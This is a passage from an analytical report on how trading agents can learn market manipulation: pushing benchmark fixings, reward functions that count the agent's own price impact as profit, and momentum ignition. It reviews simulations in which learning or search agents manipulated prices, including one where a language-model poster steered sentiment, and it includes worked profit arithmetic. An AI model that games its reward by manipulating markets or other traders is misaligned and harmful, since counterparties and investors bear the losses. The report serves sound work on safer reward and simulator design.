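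Impact that fades reverses the timing, since a shift made early is partly gone by the close. In the order-book model of Obizhaeva and Wang, each trade pays half of its own shift. If a fraction r of the shift is left when the agent unwinds, its profit before the spread is

γvQ − γ(1 − r)v²

where γ is now the initial shift per share. The coefficient multiplies both terms, so it has no effect on the best size, which is half of Q if the shift has gone by the time the agent unwinds. The profit is then γQ²/4. Doubling γ doubles the profit, which means that a designer who makes impact more expensive in this kind of simulator makes the push more attractive.

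The square-root law predicts a larger price impact from small trades than a linear formula does. For the fund's stock, it predicts that selling 50,000 shares lowers the price by 8 cents, compared with 1.25 cents under the linear permanent term. If the sale ended at the close, the contract would gain about $240,000 rather than $37,500. The trades would cost about $6,300, even if the price had fully recovered before the fund bought back. A designer who checked only the linear term would therefore underestimate the incentive several times over. However, part of the 8-cent drop is temporary, and how much of it the closing price reflects depends on how the exchange sets the close.

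The push could be hard for an agent to discover, because the $28,000 profit from the one-day push is about a hundredth of the contract's typical daily change in value, which is about $2.85 million. Without a way to remove that noise, an agent would need about 41,000 simulated closes before its average gain was two standard errors above zero. That many closes would be a lot of live trading but is not much simulation, provided the simulated close responds to the agent's trades.

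External holdings can also give an agent a reason to push the price only on some days. Suppose the fund held put options on three million shares, which pay out only if the close is below $49.80. If the price were heading for $49.82, the best push would be unprofitable, because the first two cents of the fall would add nothing to the options' payoff. If it were heading for $49.805, the same push would make about $13,000. The fund has a reason to push only when the price is heading for a close below about $49.81, so a designer who tested the agent on a few ordinary days could easily miss this behavior.

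### An order in one direction is enough

Many execution agents can only sell, or only buy, until the order is done. This restriction prevents round trips, but the agent can still push the price by choosing how much of the order to trade before the fixing.

Suppose the fund has to sell its million shares over two days, with the fixing at the close of the first. Without the contract, a risk-neutral agent would sell half each day. If it moves u shares from the second day to the first, the extra cost is (2η − γ)u² and the contract gains γuQ. This has the same effect as selling u extra shares before the fixing and buying them back afterwards, but the fund pays no extra spread because it was going to sell those shares anyway. The condition γQ > 2ε therefore becomes γQ > 0, so a contract of any size gives the agent a reason to push the price.

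With the fund's coefficients, the best schedule sells 579,000 shares on the first day and 421,000 on the second. The closing price ends two cents lower than it would with equal halves, and the fund gains a net $29,600. On the trading record this looks like an ordinary front-loaded order. Almgren and Chriss's risk-averse schedule sold a much larger share of its order on the first day, for reasons unrelated to a contract.

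### When the push is part of the fixing

So far, the fixing has been the market price after the push. Many fixings are instead averages of actual trade prices, including the prices the agent paid. Temporary impact, which was only a cost before, then also moves the fixing.

The effect is largest if the fixing is the price of the last trade before the deadline and the agent makes that trade. Its purchase at S₀ + ε + ηv sets the fixing, and the contracts gain (ε + ηv)Q. Buying one share at the ask would raise the fixing above the mid-price by half the spread. With a million contracts and a two-cent spread, that purchase would add $10,000 to the value of the contracts.

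A higher temporary-impact coefficient η now increases the profit. With γ at 10⁻⁶, a million contracts and no spread, the best push earns $333,000 when η is 2 × 10⁻⁶ and $571,000 when η is 4 × 10⁻⁶. This holds if the simulator uses η to set the trade price. If the designer instead leaves prices unchanged and subtracts an extra penalty from the reward, the penalty reduces the push.

A volume-weighted average over a window is harder to move. Let W be the number of shares that everyone else trades in the window, at prices that average the mid-price. If the agent buys at the start of the window, the first share it buys is worth more to it than it costs when

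γQ + εQ/W > 2ε

The first term comes from the other trades, which now all take place at a slightly higher price. The second comes from the agent's own purchase at the ask, which counts for one share among W. Even without permanent impact, a push can be profitable when Q is more than twice W, meaning the agent's contracts cover more than twice as many shares as other traders exchange in the window.

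The fund's contract covers three million shares. Suppose other traders trade 500,000 shares in the window, and every price shift vanishes before the next trade. Selling 100,000 shares costs the fund 26 cents a share in half-spread and temporary impact. Those sales make up a sixth of the window's volume, so they lower the average price by 4.3 cents, and the contract gains $130,000. Selling the shares and buying them back costs $52,000, leaving the fund a profit of $78,000.

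Duffie and Dworczak (2014), in *Robust Benchmark Design*, study how an administrator should calculate a fixing when the data come from agents whose profits depend on it, and favour volume-weighted averages. A longer window also helps, because it raises W and forces a manipulator to keep up the pressure for longer. However, End, Haas and Leonard (2026), in *Assessing Market Manipulation Claims in Benchmark Trading Matters*, point out that a longer window also means an honest trader's own execution can differ more from the published average.

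### A simulated trader that lost money to move a benchmark

*An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, University of Michigan, 2019) tested the trade-off in a simulated market for a single security, with ten background traders and one manipulator. The benchmark was the volume-weighted average price of all trades in a run of 10,000 steps, so the manipulator's own trades counted toward it. Each trader arrived at random about 50 times per run, submitted an order for one unit each time, and could hold at most ten units, long or short.

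Background traders valued the security using their own noisy observations of its underlying value, which fluctuated around 100,000, and their personal reasons for holding it or not. They set their order prices partly at random, asking for a margin of up to 1,000 on each trade. Nobody inferred anything from the manipulator's orders, so the manipulator had to raise the benchmark by trading at prices that would raise the average, rather than by convincing others that the security was worth more.

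The manipulator's score was its trading result plus the value of its external holdings, which were either 40 units that gained when the benchmark rose or 40 that gained when it fell. Through trading, it could hold at most 10 units, a quarter of the size of its external holdings. It traded like a background trader, except that it shifted its prices by 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 in the direction that helped its external holdings.

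Shearer and colleagues looked for an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no trader gains by switching to another available strategy. They ran at least 50,000 simulations for each combination of strategies they examined, in three markets that differed in how much the underlying value moved and how precisely traders could observe it. In an equilibrium of each market, the manipulator chose a shift of 2,500, or 2.5% of the average underlying value, over both smaller shifts and a shift of 5,000, as one would expect if the cost of pushing rises faster than the gain.

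The manipulator did worse in the market than it would have without shifting its prices, but its benchmark holdings more than made up the difference. The background traders were better off because the manipulator accepted bad prices, so they had no reason to avoid it. The combined gains from trading in the market fell because those prices led traders into positions they would not otherwise have chosen. Anyone on the other side of the manipulator's benchmark contract would bear the loss, but the simulation did not include them.

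This is evidence that the incentive survives in a market with an order book and strategic opponents. It is weaker evidence about learning, because the manipulator chose from five fixed strategies that ignored the state of the market. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) added manipulators whose strategies came from deep reinforcement learning, and again the manipulator gave up trading profit and more than recovered it on the benchmark. The market in the 2019 study had only eleven traders, so each supplied a large share of the volume behind the average. In a market with thousands of traders, W would be far larger, and the same 40 units would not justify the same push.

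*Option market making with hedging-induced market impact* (Aubert, Chevalier and Ly Vath, 2026) models a dealer who quotes prices for an option and hedges it by trading the underlying stock. The hedges have both permanent and fading impact on the stock price, so they change the value of the option. Aubert and colleagues prove that their market allows neither profitable round trips nor transaction-triggered manipulation, before training a neural network to set the dealer's quotes. They assume that a third party, such as a regulator, constrains how the dealer hedges. An unconstrained agent with the same option in its reward would have more room to choose trades for their effect on the payoff.

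A trader can also push a price without paying trading costs for the push. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025), a reinforcement-learning trader controlled a language model that posted to a social media feed read by the other traders in a simulated market. The agent learned to increase its reward by manipulating the sentiment of the posts. An impact cost term charges for shares traded, so it doesn't charge the agent for a price move that starts with a post.

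### Large contracts on small markets

The incentive depends on how many contracts a trader holds relative to the trading that sets the price. According to Anthony Zhang (2019), contract volume in benchmark markets is often much larger than the volume of the underlying trades that set the benchmark. A trader with a large contract position may therefore need to trade only a little of the underlying asset to raise the position's value. Contract volume can exceed underlying volume because two parties can agree on any number of cash-settled contracts without delivering the asset.

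India's case against the US trading firm Jane Street is a large, disputed example. On 3 July 2025, the market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), issued an interim order without first hearing the firm. *Jane Street files appeal in SAT, says Sebi probe 'biased, pre-determined'* (Tiwari, 2025) summarises the alleged strategy, in which Jane Street bought the shares in the Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank stocks, and futures on them, aggressively enough to push up the index. It then allegedly unwound those purchases while holding much larger positions in index options that gained as the index fell.

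In this account the firm pushes the price at which it opens the options position rather than the price at which the position pays out, but the arithmetic is the same. An agent that buys v shares, takes on Q contracts that gain when the price falls, and then sells the shares earns γvQ on the contracts and pays the usual cost of the round trip. For this to work, the contracts must be priced from the index while it is still high.

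SEBI put the unlawful gains at about ₹4,843 crore (48.4 billion rupees) and barred Jane Street from the Indian market until it deposited that sum. The firm paid the money into escrow, and SEBI lifted the ban on 18 July 2025, according to Business Today's *Sebi tells SAT that Jane Street has enough data to respond*.

Jane Street denies the allegations and describes its trades as index arbitrage, which means exploiting price differences between an index's shares, futures and options. The New Indian Express' *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation* reports the firm's account of two earlier reviews, one by the National Stock Exchange and one by SEBI's own surveillance department. The firm says that in 48 of the 53 periods examined, neither review could establish that its trading had moved the index in a way that benefited its options. The reviews covered January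 2023 to April 2024, while the interim order runs to March 2025, so they leave out its last eleven months. The figures come from the firm's lawyers, who are still trying to obtain the full surveillance report.

No court or tribunal has decided whether the trades were manipulative. In its appeal to the Securities Appellate Tribunal, the firm asks for documents, including order logs and the correspondence between SEBI and the exchange. SEBI replied that it had already supplied the material it relied on, along with more than 10 gigabytes of data, and that the interim order could "probably be vacated" if the firm showed that its trading was not manipulation. Tiwari (2026) reported in *Jane Street appeal* that the tribunal reserved its decision on 21 October 2026. SEBI says its investigation is still under way.

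### Ordinary trades that move a fixing

Heavy trading just before a fixing is often ordinary business. End and colleagues, who study how to assess manipulation claims, list several reasons for it. An index fund that receives new money has to buy at the closing price because its investors expect the return of the index, and the price might change between an earlier purchase and the close. Options dealers adjust their hedges as prices move, which in a volatile market can mean trading close to or during the fixing.

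Dealers who accept orders "at the fix" are harder to tell apart from manipulators. When a client asks to buy gold at whatever price the London auction sets, the dealer carries the risk that the price will rise before then, so the dealer may buy gold before the auction begins. End and colleagues note that such purchases can push up the price just before the fixing, which would look like a sign of manipulation in a superficial analysis.

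The dealer also profits from its own impact. Suppose the client orders 100,000 units and γ is 10⁻⁶ dollars per unit. Buying them in small pieces raises the price by ten cents, but the dealer pays an average of only five cents above the starting price. If the price is still ten cents higher at the fixing, the client pays the full ten cents, and the dealer earns $5,000 before temporary impact and the spread. An honest hedger and a manipulator can therefore make the same trades and the same profit for different reasons. End and colleagues add that pre-hedging may benefit clients through tighter spreads, and they recommend examining the dealer's order book and risk management before treating the trades as suspicious.

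A US court drew a similar line in *CFTC v. Wilson* (2018). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, claimed that the trader Donald Wilson and his firm, DRW, had manipulated the price of an interest-rate futures contract by bidding in the window in which the exchange set the daily settlement price. DRW held contracts that gained from a higher settlement price. After a trial, the judge rejected the claim because DRW had bid in the honest belief that the contract was worth more than its price, and the regulator had not shown that the resulting prices were artificial.

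The firm's reasons for bidding mattered to that outcome, and a trained agent may leave no comparable record of its reasons. If its reward includes contracts valued at the fixing, every trade it makes near the fixing reflects both the cost of the order and the gain on the contracts. An investigator can compare it with a second agent trained on the same order without the contracts. If the fund's agent sells 579,000 shares before the close and the second agent sells 500,000, the fund's agent sold the extra 79,000 because of the contract. An impact cost term charges only for trades, so a bid like DRW's that lifts the settlement price without being filled would cost an agent nothing.

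## Rewards that count the agent's own price impact as profit

The pension fund's contract gained from a price move because its payoff depended on the closing price. An agent's own shares can gain in the same way if the designer scores the agent on marked value, which is the value of a holding at the current market price, even if nobody would buy the whole holding at that price. Each purchase then raises the price of the shares the agent already holds, and the rise counts as profit.

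### Scoring an agent on marked value

FinRL Contest's *Environment*, the documentation for a series of competitions between trading agents, gives the usual form of this reward. The portfolio's value at step t is

vₜ = bₜ + pₜ·hₜ

where bₜ is cash, pₜ the list of current prices and hₜ the list of holdings. The reward is the change from vₜ to vₜ₊₁. In the documentation's example, an agent holds 10 shares of a $200 stock and buys five more. The price goes to $201, and the agent earns a reward of $15, a dollar on each of its 15 shares.

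When the competition simulates trading on historical prices, the agent cannot have caused that rise. But the formula does not depend on why the price rose, so the reward would still be $15 if the purchase itself had lifted the price to $201. A purchase can have this effect in a simulator that adds permanent impact to its prices, and in a live market where the agent keeps learning from real quotes.

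### How a cost becomes a paper gain

Suppose an agent starts with no shares and buys X shares at a constant speed over T days in the continuous-time Almgren and Chriss model. Permanent impact costs the agent ½γX² at any speed, as in a sale. But the purchases also raise the market price by γX, which adds γX² to the marked value of the agent's shares. Permanent impact therefore produces a net paper gain of ½γX².

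After the half-spread and temporary impact,

marked profit = ½γX² − εX − ηX²/T

For a million shares with the Almgren and Chriss parameters, the paper gain is $125,000, the half-spread costs $62,500 and temporary impact costs $2.5 million divided by the number of days. The paper gain exceeds the temporary cost once the buying takes more than 20 days, and it covers the half-spread as well after 40. (With one trade a day instead of continuous buying, the thresholds are 19 and 38 days.)

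| Days spent buying | Temporary cost | Marked profit when buying ends | Cash result after selling at the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $500,000 | −$437,500 | −$1,125,000 |
| 20 | $125,000 | −$62,500 | −$375,000 |
| 40 | $62,500 | $0 | −$250,000 |
| 60 | $41,700 | $20,800 | −$208,300 |
| 250 | $10,000 | $52,500 | −$145,000 |

Every round trip in the last column loses money, so this price formula passes Huberman and Stanzl's test, but the agent still receives a positive reward for the first half of a losing round trip.

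The temporary cost trains the agent to buy slowly, and buying slowly enough makes that cost smaller than the paper gain. Doubling η to discourage the agent would move the break-even point from 40 days to 80. The spread is a better deterrent for small positions, because below 500,000 shares the half-spread exceeds the paper gain at any speed.

An agent that already holds shares has a stronger incentive, because buying n more shares raises the marked value of its existing x shares by γnx. The arithmetic is the same as for the contract in the last section, with the holding in place of the contracts. Once the agent holds more than 250,000 shares, the gain from the first share it buys in a day exceeds the half-spread. With a million shares, the most profitable purchase in one day is about 41,700 shares, for a paper profit of about $3,900. The most profitable purchase is larger the next day because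 the holding has grown.

The agent might take a long time to discover this, because a million shares gain or lose about $950,000 on a typical day. The agent would need roughly 240,000 simulated days before its average gain was two standard errors above zero. FinRL Contest runs many copies of its market in parallel on graphics processors, and a simulator with price impact could collect large samples the same way.

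Under the square-root law, the agent doesn't need to trade slowly to show a paper gain. At any speed, it pays an average of two thirds of the final price shift on top of the starting price, while the market price includes the whole shift, so the paper gain averages a third of the shift per share. For the 500,000-share order that moves the example stock by 25 cents, the gain is about $42,000, or $11,000 after the half-spread, even if the agent finishes within a day. This assumes that the simulator values the holding before the price starts to fall back.

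### What the end of the episode leaves out

The changes in marked value over an episode add up to the final value minus the starting value, because the intermediate values cancel. The total therefore depends on what the agent holds at the last step and the price used to value it.

If the agent must finish with no shares, its final value is all cash, and the paper gains disappear as it sells. Tsaknaki and colleagues' simulator closed the position at the end of each episode, which ruled out this false profit. An execution agent that sells its whole order also gets an accurate score, because its total reward is the negative of the implementation shortfall.

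Agents that manage portfolios usually have no such deadline. Their episodes end when the price data run out, even if they still hold shares. In the 60-day example, an agent that stops after buying keeps its $20,800 and never pays the $229,000 that selling would cost. Even if it has to sell later, discounting reduces the weight of the loss. At 1% per step, the rate in the Tsaknaki experiment, a loss 250 steps away counts for about 8% of its size.

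When impact fades, the timing of the last purchase matters more. Take the order-book model of Obizhaeva and Wang with a one-day half-life, and suppose the agent buys a million shares in one block. Before the spread, it shows these results:

- Right after the purchase, the price is 25 cents higher and the agent has paid 12.5 cents extra per share, so it shows a profit of $125,000.
- A day later, half of the shift has gone and the profit is zero.
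- After two days, the agent shows a loss of $62,500, and the loss approaches $125,000 as the rest of the shift fades.

The purchase therefore lowers the agent's reward if the episode runs long enough, but raises it if the episode ends on the day of the purchase. If the agent already held a million shares and bought 500,000 more in the final step, its marked value would rise by $125,000 after the half-spread. An agent could learn to buy heavily just before each episode ends. If the episodes ended at a market close, these trades would look much like marking the close.

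After the episode ends, the price falls back and whoever holds the shares takes the loss. If the agent runs a fund, that includes investors who joined at the inflated price.

### Funds whose own buying raised their returns

Real funds show a similar pattern. *Ponzi Funds* (van der Beck, Bouchaud and Villamaina, 2024) studied 1,868 US exchange-traded funds (ETFs) using daily data from 2019 to 2024. When investors put money into an ETF, it usually buys more of its existing holdings that day. These purchases raise the prices of the holdings and therefore the fund's return, which attracts more money. The title refers to the resulting transfer of wealth from late investors to early ones; the paper does not accuse the funds of fraud.

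The effect depends on how large a fund's holdings are relative to the daily trading volume of the underlying shares. One fund in the study held positions worth about 20 times that volume, so a 1% inflow meant buying 20% of a day's volume. The fund's price quadrupled between March and August 2021 and then collapsed. For the median fund, the same inflow would mean buying about 0.02% of a day's volume.

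Money might also flow into a fund because of good news about the shares it holds, which would raise their prices anyway. To separate the two causes, van der Beck and colleagues compared funds whose holdings were easy to trade with funds whose holdings were not. News should affect both, but price impact should be larger where the fund's purchases are large relative to trading volume. On this measure, large, concentrated funds' own price impact explained 8% of the variation in their returns over time. About half the initial impact reversed within five to ten days.

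ETF investors responded almost equally to returns from price impact and to other returns, and van der Beck and colleagues estimate that the price impact of the resulting flows moves about $500 million a day between investors. A training algorithm that rewards marked value has a similar problem, because it receives one number that combines good stock selection with the agent's own impact. But the ETFs were mostly reinvesting new money by rule, so the study is evidence of how large the effect is, not of whether a trading program would seek it.

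### Valuing a holding at what it would sell for

Caccioli, Bouchaud and Farmer (2012), in *A proposal for impact-adjusted valuation*, suggest replacing the market price with the average price the holder could expect from selling everything. Under the square-root law, that gives

value = p₀Q(1 − ⅔I)

where p₀ is the current price, Q the number of shares and I the price impact of selling them all, as a fraction of the price. For the 500,000 shares in the earlier example, the market price suggests a gain of $42,000 before the spread. The formula instead gives a loss of $42,000, because selling would cost the agent two thirds of the shift it had caused.

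The correction is small in very liquid markets. Caccioli and colleagues give rough estimates, mostly for early 2008, of how far selling a position moves the price. For positions equal to one day's volume in futures and ten days' volume in stocks, the price moves by about 0.4% for German government bond futures, 1.6% for S&P 500 futures and 6.3% for Microsoft shares. For credit default swaps, which insure against a borrower's default, they estimate 20%. These figures take Y as 1, at the high end of the estimates.

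Borrowed money makes the error dangerous. An investor whose assets are λ times their own capital loses all of that capital if selling costs more than 1/λ of the assets' marked value. With the formula above, this happens when λ exceeds 3/(2I), or about 25 for the Microsoft position and 7.5 for the credit default swaps. At marked values, the position looks less leveraged than it is, because the investor's own buying raises the price and so increases their apparent capital. In *A proposal for impact-adjusted valuation*, an investor who valued the position at what selling it would bring in would see leverage climb while still buying and could stop.

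Caccioli and colleagues also warn that if volatility rises and volume falls in a crisis, their formula would cut the value of every holding and could force more sales. They recommend estimating volatility and volume over about six months and leaving out the most recent week.

Other work reaches similar conclusions under different price models. In the abstract of a talk, Kevin Webster describes a proof that, in the Obizhaeva and Wang model, price impact always inflates profit measured at the mid-price, and that the excess either fades or vanishes when the trader sells. *Stochastic portfolio theory with price impact* (2025) warns against comparing two strategies before the investor has sold out of both and returned to the benchmark portfolio. *Avellaneda-Stoikov and Cartea-Jaimungal as One Framework* (2026), which concerns dealers who quote buy and sell prices, subtracts a separate liquidation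 cost for the spread, price impact and time needed to unwind.

*Market Informedness and Market-Maker Profitability* (2026) uses part of this idea in a reinforcement-learning reward. Each simulated dealer's reward is the change in the value of its holdings at the best quotes, excluding its own resting orders, minus a penalty for the size of the holdings. This exclusion prevents a dealer from raising its reward by posting a higher bid. But the best quote still includes any price shift caused by the dealer's earlier trades, and it applies only to the few shares available at that price.

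The reward also includes a final penalty that grows with the square of the leftover holding. The paper gain from permanent impact grows with the square too, so for an agent that started with no shares, a penalty of at least ½γ per share squared would cancel the gain at any size, while a smaller penalty would leave some of it.

### Whether Abbade and Costa's environments mark up the agent's holdings

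Abbade and Costa's training environments calculate all their rewards from portfolio value, so the rewards depend on the prices used to value the portfolio. The environments track each stock's permanent price shift as it fades and can include it in the agent's inputs.

Abbade and Costa do not say whether the price used to value the portfolio includes the tracked shift. Their formula for one of the agent's inputs uses a price labeled "adj", which they do not define. The label could mean adjusted for impact, but in stock data it usually means adjusted for dividends and share splits. The code is public, so a user can check.

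If none of the prices include the shift, the agent gets no paper gain, but it also pays very little for permanent impact. It pays for only half of each trade's own shift, and on later purchases it does not pay for the shift left by earlier ones. With the Almgren and Chriss value of γ, buying a million shares in 50 equal daily trades would incur a permanent-impact charge of $2,500, compared with $125,000 in the continuous model.

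If the shift does enter the portfolio value, the five-day half-life limits the paper gain. With the Almgren and Chriss coefficients, an agent that starts with no shares and buys steadily until the episode ends recovers at most about a fifth of its temporary cost. The paper gain could exceed the temporary cost only if the half-life were longer than about 23 trading days, whatever the pace of buying. Purchases in the last few steps could still be profitable on paper for an agent with a large existing holding. In the margin-trading environment, the agent's own purchases might also increase the capital it can borrow against.

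A designer can test any environment of this kind by supplying constant prices, setting the spread and other trading costs to zero, and having the agent buy some shares and hold them. If the portfolio's reported value rises, the environment is counting the agent's own impact as profit.

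## Trades that draw other traders in: momentum ignition

An agent whose reward counts its own price impact as profit usually loses that gain as it sells. In momentum ignition, the agent tries to get other traders to push the price further before it sells, so that the gain can survive the sale. Whether they do depends on why one trader's purchase moves the price.

### Why a price stays moved

Albert Kyle offered an explanation in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985). In his model, one trader knows what a security will be worth at the end of the day. Other traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its value, such as a need for cash. A market maker takes the other side of every trade but sees only the sum of all the orders, and sets the price to the value he expects given that sum:

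P = P₀ + λ(x + u)

Here x is the informed trader's order, u is the total of the uninformed orders, and λ is the price shift per share. (It has nothing to do with the risk aversion that λ stood for in the Almgren and Chriss model.)

If the security will be worth V, the informed trader makes x(V − P₀ − λx). Her best order is (V − P₀)/2λ, which moves the price halfway to V. The market maker, for his part, has to judge how much of a typical order total comes from someone like her. Only one value of λ is consistent with both calculations:

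λ = σᵥ/(2σᵤ)

where σᵥ is the standard deviation of the security's value and σᵤ that of the uninformed orders. Suppose that the value of the pension fund's stock has a standard deviation of 95 cents and the uninformed orders one of 1.9 million shares. Then λ is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ dollars per share, the same as γ in the Almgren and Chriss example.

In this model, permanent impact is a change in the market maker's beliefs. The price stays up after a purchase because he has raised his estimate of the asset's value and has learned nothing since to lower it. Researchers still use similar set-ups. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), for example, language-model traders learn the asset's value each period and trade against a market maker who sees only total order flow.

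Since the market maker can't tell the orders apart, an uninformed purchase moves the price as much as an informed one. A later sale of the same size lowers the price just as far, so this price impact alone does not make the purchase profitable.

### Passing for an informed trader

Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale (1992) proved in *Stock-Price Manipulation* that a trader with no information can profit just by buying and selling shares, without spreading false news. This is possible even if every investor reasons correctly and maximises expected utility, as long as investors think the trader may be informed.

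In an invented example, a stock trades at $50 and would be worth $52 if the company announced good news. Half of the large buyers know that the news is coming, and the other half are pretending to know.

1. A trader with no information buys 100,000 shares over several hours, as an informed trader would.
2. Investors notice the buying. They can't tell which kind of buyer she is, so they raise their estimate halfway, to $51. She has paid an average of $50.50 on the way up.
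3. She stops buying and waits. Nothing happens to contradict the idea that she knew something.
4. She sells before the news is due, at an average of $50.80, and makes $30,000.
5. No news comes, and the price returns to $50. The people who bought from her lose 80 cents a share.

The manipulator profits only if her sales lower the price by less than her purchases raised it, the asymmetry that Fox and colleagues described. If investors took her first sale as proof that she was uninformed, the price would fall before she had sold much. Informed traders must therefore take profits at the same stage, so that selling doesn't distinguish her from them. Manipulators must also be fairly rare, because if only one large buyer in ten were informed, investors would raise the price by 20 cents instead of a dollar.

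An agent can learn this strategy without understanding why it works. It only needs to try buying and then selling in a market where other traders respond this way, and to receive a higher reward for doing so.

### A minimal model with trend followers

Other traders can also push the price further without trying to work out who is buying. Many strategies simply buy what has been rising. Suppose such traders respond to each purchase by moving the price again, by a fraction φ of the shift that the purchase caused. An agent buys v shares in one step, waits for the trend followers and sells in one step. With permanent impact γ and temporary impact η per share:

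- The agent pays S₀ + ηv.
- Its purchase lifts the market price to S₀ + γv.
- The trend followers lift it to S₀ + γ(1 + φ)v.
- The agent sells at S₀ + γ(1 + φ)v − ηv.

The difference between the two trade prices, times the number of shares, is

profit = [γ(1 + φ) − 2η]v²

With γ = 1 and η = 0.7, the agent loses 0.4v² if there are no trend followers. The cost formula passes Huberman and Stanzl's test for profitable round trips because η is more than half of γ. With trend followers, the agent makes a profit whenever φ is above 0.4, even though γ and η are unchanged.

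In dollars, let γ be 10⁻⁶ and η 0.7 × 10⁻⁶, and let the agent buy 100,000 shares at a starting price of $50:

| Trend followers' response φ | Price before the sale | Agent sells at | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50.10 | $50.03 | −$4,000 |
| 0.2 | $50.12 | $50.05 | −$2,000 |
| 0.4 | $50.14 | $50.07 | $0 |
| 0.6 | $50.16 | $50.09 | $2,000 |
| 0.8 | $50.18 | $50.11 | $4,000 |

A two-cent spread would take $2,000 from every row, but with a φ above 0.4 the agent could overcome it by trading more.

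Trend followers may also respond to the price rise that their own buying causes. If each round of buying moves the price φ times as much as the round before, the total rise approaches γv/(1 − φ). In that case, an agent that waits for the trend to run out profits at any φ above about 0.29. At a φ of 0.6, the price reaches $50.25 and the profit is $11,000 instead of $2,000.

The temporary charge normally leads an agent to trade slowly, but trend followers can make it better to trade quickly. If the agent splits its sale into two halves, it saves $3,500 in temporary impact, but the first half sets off selling by the trend followers, which lowers the price of the second. At a φ of 0.6 this costs $4,000, so one large sale is better. The same comparison holds for the purchase. In this model, the break-even φ for trading in bursts is 0.4, the same as for the round trip.

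The danger is greatest when temporary impact is small relative to permanent impact. In the Almgren and Chriss example, the temporary impact coefficient η is ten times the permanent coefficient γ for a trade that takes a day. The round trip would be profitable only if φ were above 19 with a single round of trend following, or above 0.95 with endless rounds.

### What the reward and the simulator reveal

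At a φ of 0.6, the model correctly charges the agent $14,000 for temporary impact. The agent gains $10,000 from its own permanent impact and another $6,000 from the trend followers. If the designer scores the agent on marked value, the $6,000 looks like an ordinary gain from a rise in the price of a stock it holds.

Whether an agent can learn the trade therefore depends on where it trains. The same purchase and sale of 100,000 shares gives three different results:

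| Training environment | Price after the purchase | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded prices, with temporary impact charged | $50.00 | −$14,000 |
| Fixed impact formula | $50.10 | −$4,000 |
| Responsive simulator or live market with φ = 0.6 | $50.16 | $2,000 |

In the replay and fixed-formula environments, the agent loses money each time it tries the trade, so training steers it away. An agent that keeps learning after deployment could discover fairly quickly that the same trade is profitable. If a round trip takes ten minutes, random price moves give its profit a standard deviation of about $15,000. The agent would need roughly 230 attempts before its average profit was two standard errors above zero, far fewer than the 41,000 closes that the pension fund's push would take.

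Fitting γ to past trades would reveal the opportunity only if the trend followers also responded to ordinary orders, because the measured permanent impact would then include their response.

Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained three kinds of reinforcement-learning trader on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. One kind, called a "manipulator", received a bonus for turnover and put little weight on later rewards. It learned to move in and out of positions quickly. But the prices were historical records that did not react to any of the agents, so the experiment could not show whether the manipulator would have learned to move a price.

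### A search that found the trade, and a control that did not

Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, directly compared a responsive market with a fixed price path. His simulated stock had a constant fundamental value of 10,000. The market had 900 ordinary traders, who placed orders for one share at a time. Each trader's forecast combined a return to fundamental value, a continuation of the recent trend, and a random term. An additional trader could buy one share, sell one share or do nothing at 800 points in each run.

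A genetic algorithm chose those 800 actions by keeping the best candidates, recombining them and changing some of their parts at random. It started from 10,000 random lists of actions, scored each list by its profit and ran for 1,500 generations, which took 15 million simulated markets. The score did not include any term for trends or other traders. Mizuta valued shares left at the end at 10,000 each, whatever the market price, so the trader could not profit just by pushing up the price of shares it still held.

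The best sequence of actions began with heavy buying, which raised the price. The price then kept rising while the trader bought much less, because the trend rule outweighed the value rule, under which the stock was already too expensive. Later the trader sold over a long stretch, at higher prices than it had paid. In the control, where its orders could not move the price, the same search algorithm mostly bought while the price was below fundamental value.

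The control makes this good evidence that a search for profit can find the pattern when price impact and trend followers are present. Mizuta ran the search only once, so the result does not show how often this would happen. Every simulated market also used the same random numbers, so the algorithm could fit its 800 actions to one particular sequence of events. It produced a fixed list of actions for that sequence rather than a policy that could respond to a new one.

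The ordinary traders were also extreme trend followers. The trend rule's weight ranged up to 100, compared with 1 for each of the other rules, so a typical trader expected the recent price move to repeat almost in full. The simulated returns resembled real ones in having frequent extreme moves and clustered volatility, but many different mixtures of traders could produce those features.

Zhou and colleagues trained a neural network to trade for 2,000 days at a time in a simulated market that also contained traders who herd. The network learned a four-stage cycle: about 26 days of aggressive buying, 38 days of simultaneous buying and selling that pushed the price up, 130 days of gradual selling, and 28 days in which the price settled back. It completed between 8 and 11 cycles per run. All 20 runs made money, with an average return of 37.7%.

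Much of the second stage was wash trading, in which a trader buys from and sells to itself to make a stock look active. When Zhou and colleagues removed the price impact of those trades, average profit rose slightly, from 36.7% to 39.7%, and the cycles became less frequent. They attribute the cycles to feedback between herding and price impact, not to any single market rule. Their cycles vanished under linear impact, whereas the minimal model allows a profit with linear impact once φ is large enough. Herding in their study may have been too weak to make the trade profitable without the extra gain from concave impact.

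### Posts in place of purchases

A trader can also influence other traders through social-media posts, as in Byrd's experiment. About every 30 seconds, his agent chose how many shares to trade, up to a holding of 1,000 long or short, and how positive or negative the language model's next post should be. About once a minute, another trader classified the sentiment of a sample of recent posts and traded in the same direction.

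The agent's reward was the percentage change in its portfolio value. It had no instruction to mislead anyone and no information about what its second number did. Byrd ran 180 trials with the agent unable to post, then 180 with posting allowed, using five days of recorded Nasdaq orders for eight stocks and an exchange-traded fund.

With posting, the agent's average profit per trial rose 50%, from about $533 to $803, and it was higher for seven of the nine securities. Byrd concludes that the agent learned to steer the other trader. However, profits varied so much that the increase would be only about 1.4 standard errors if the trials were independent. Byrd also measured both set-ups on the agent's training data. In an earlier test without the other trader, the agent made far less on new data, about $20 on average.

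Little of the extra profit came from the trader who read the posts, who lost only about $2.50 more per trial when the agent could post, about a hundredth of the agent's gain. The rest must have come from the other orders, which were recordings. Real traders on the losing side might have withdrawn or changed their prices. The profit figures also do not show whether the agent posted optimistic messages when it held shares and pessimistic ones when it had bet on a fall, which would be the most direct sign of manipulation.

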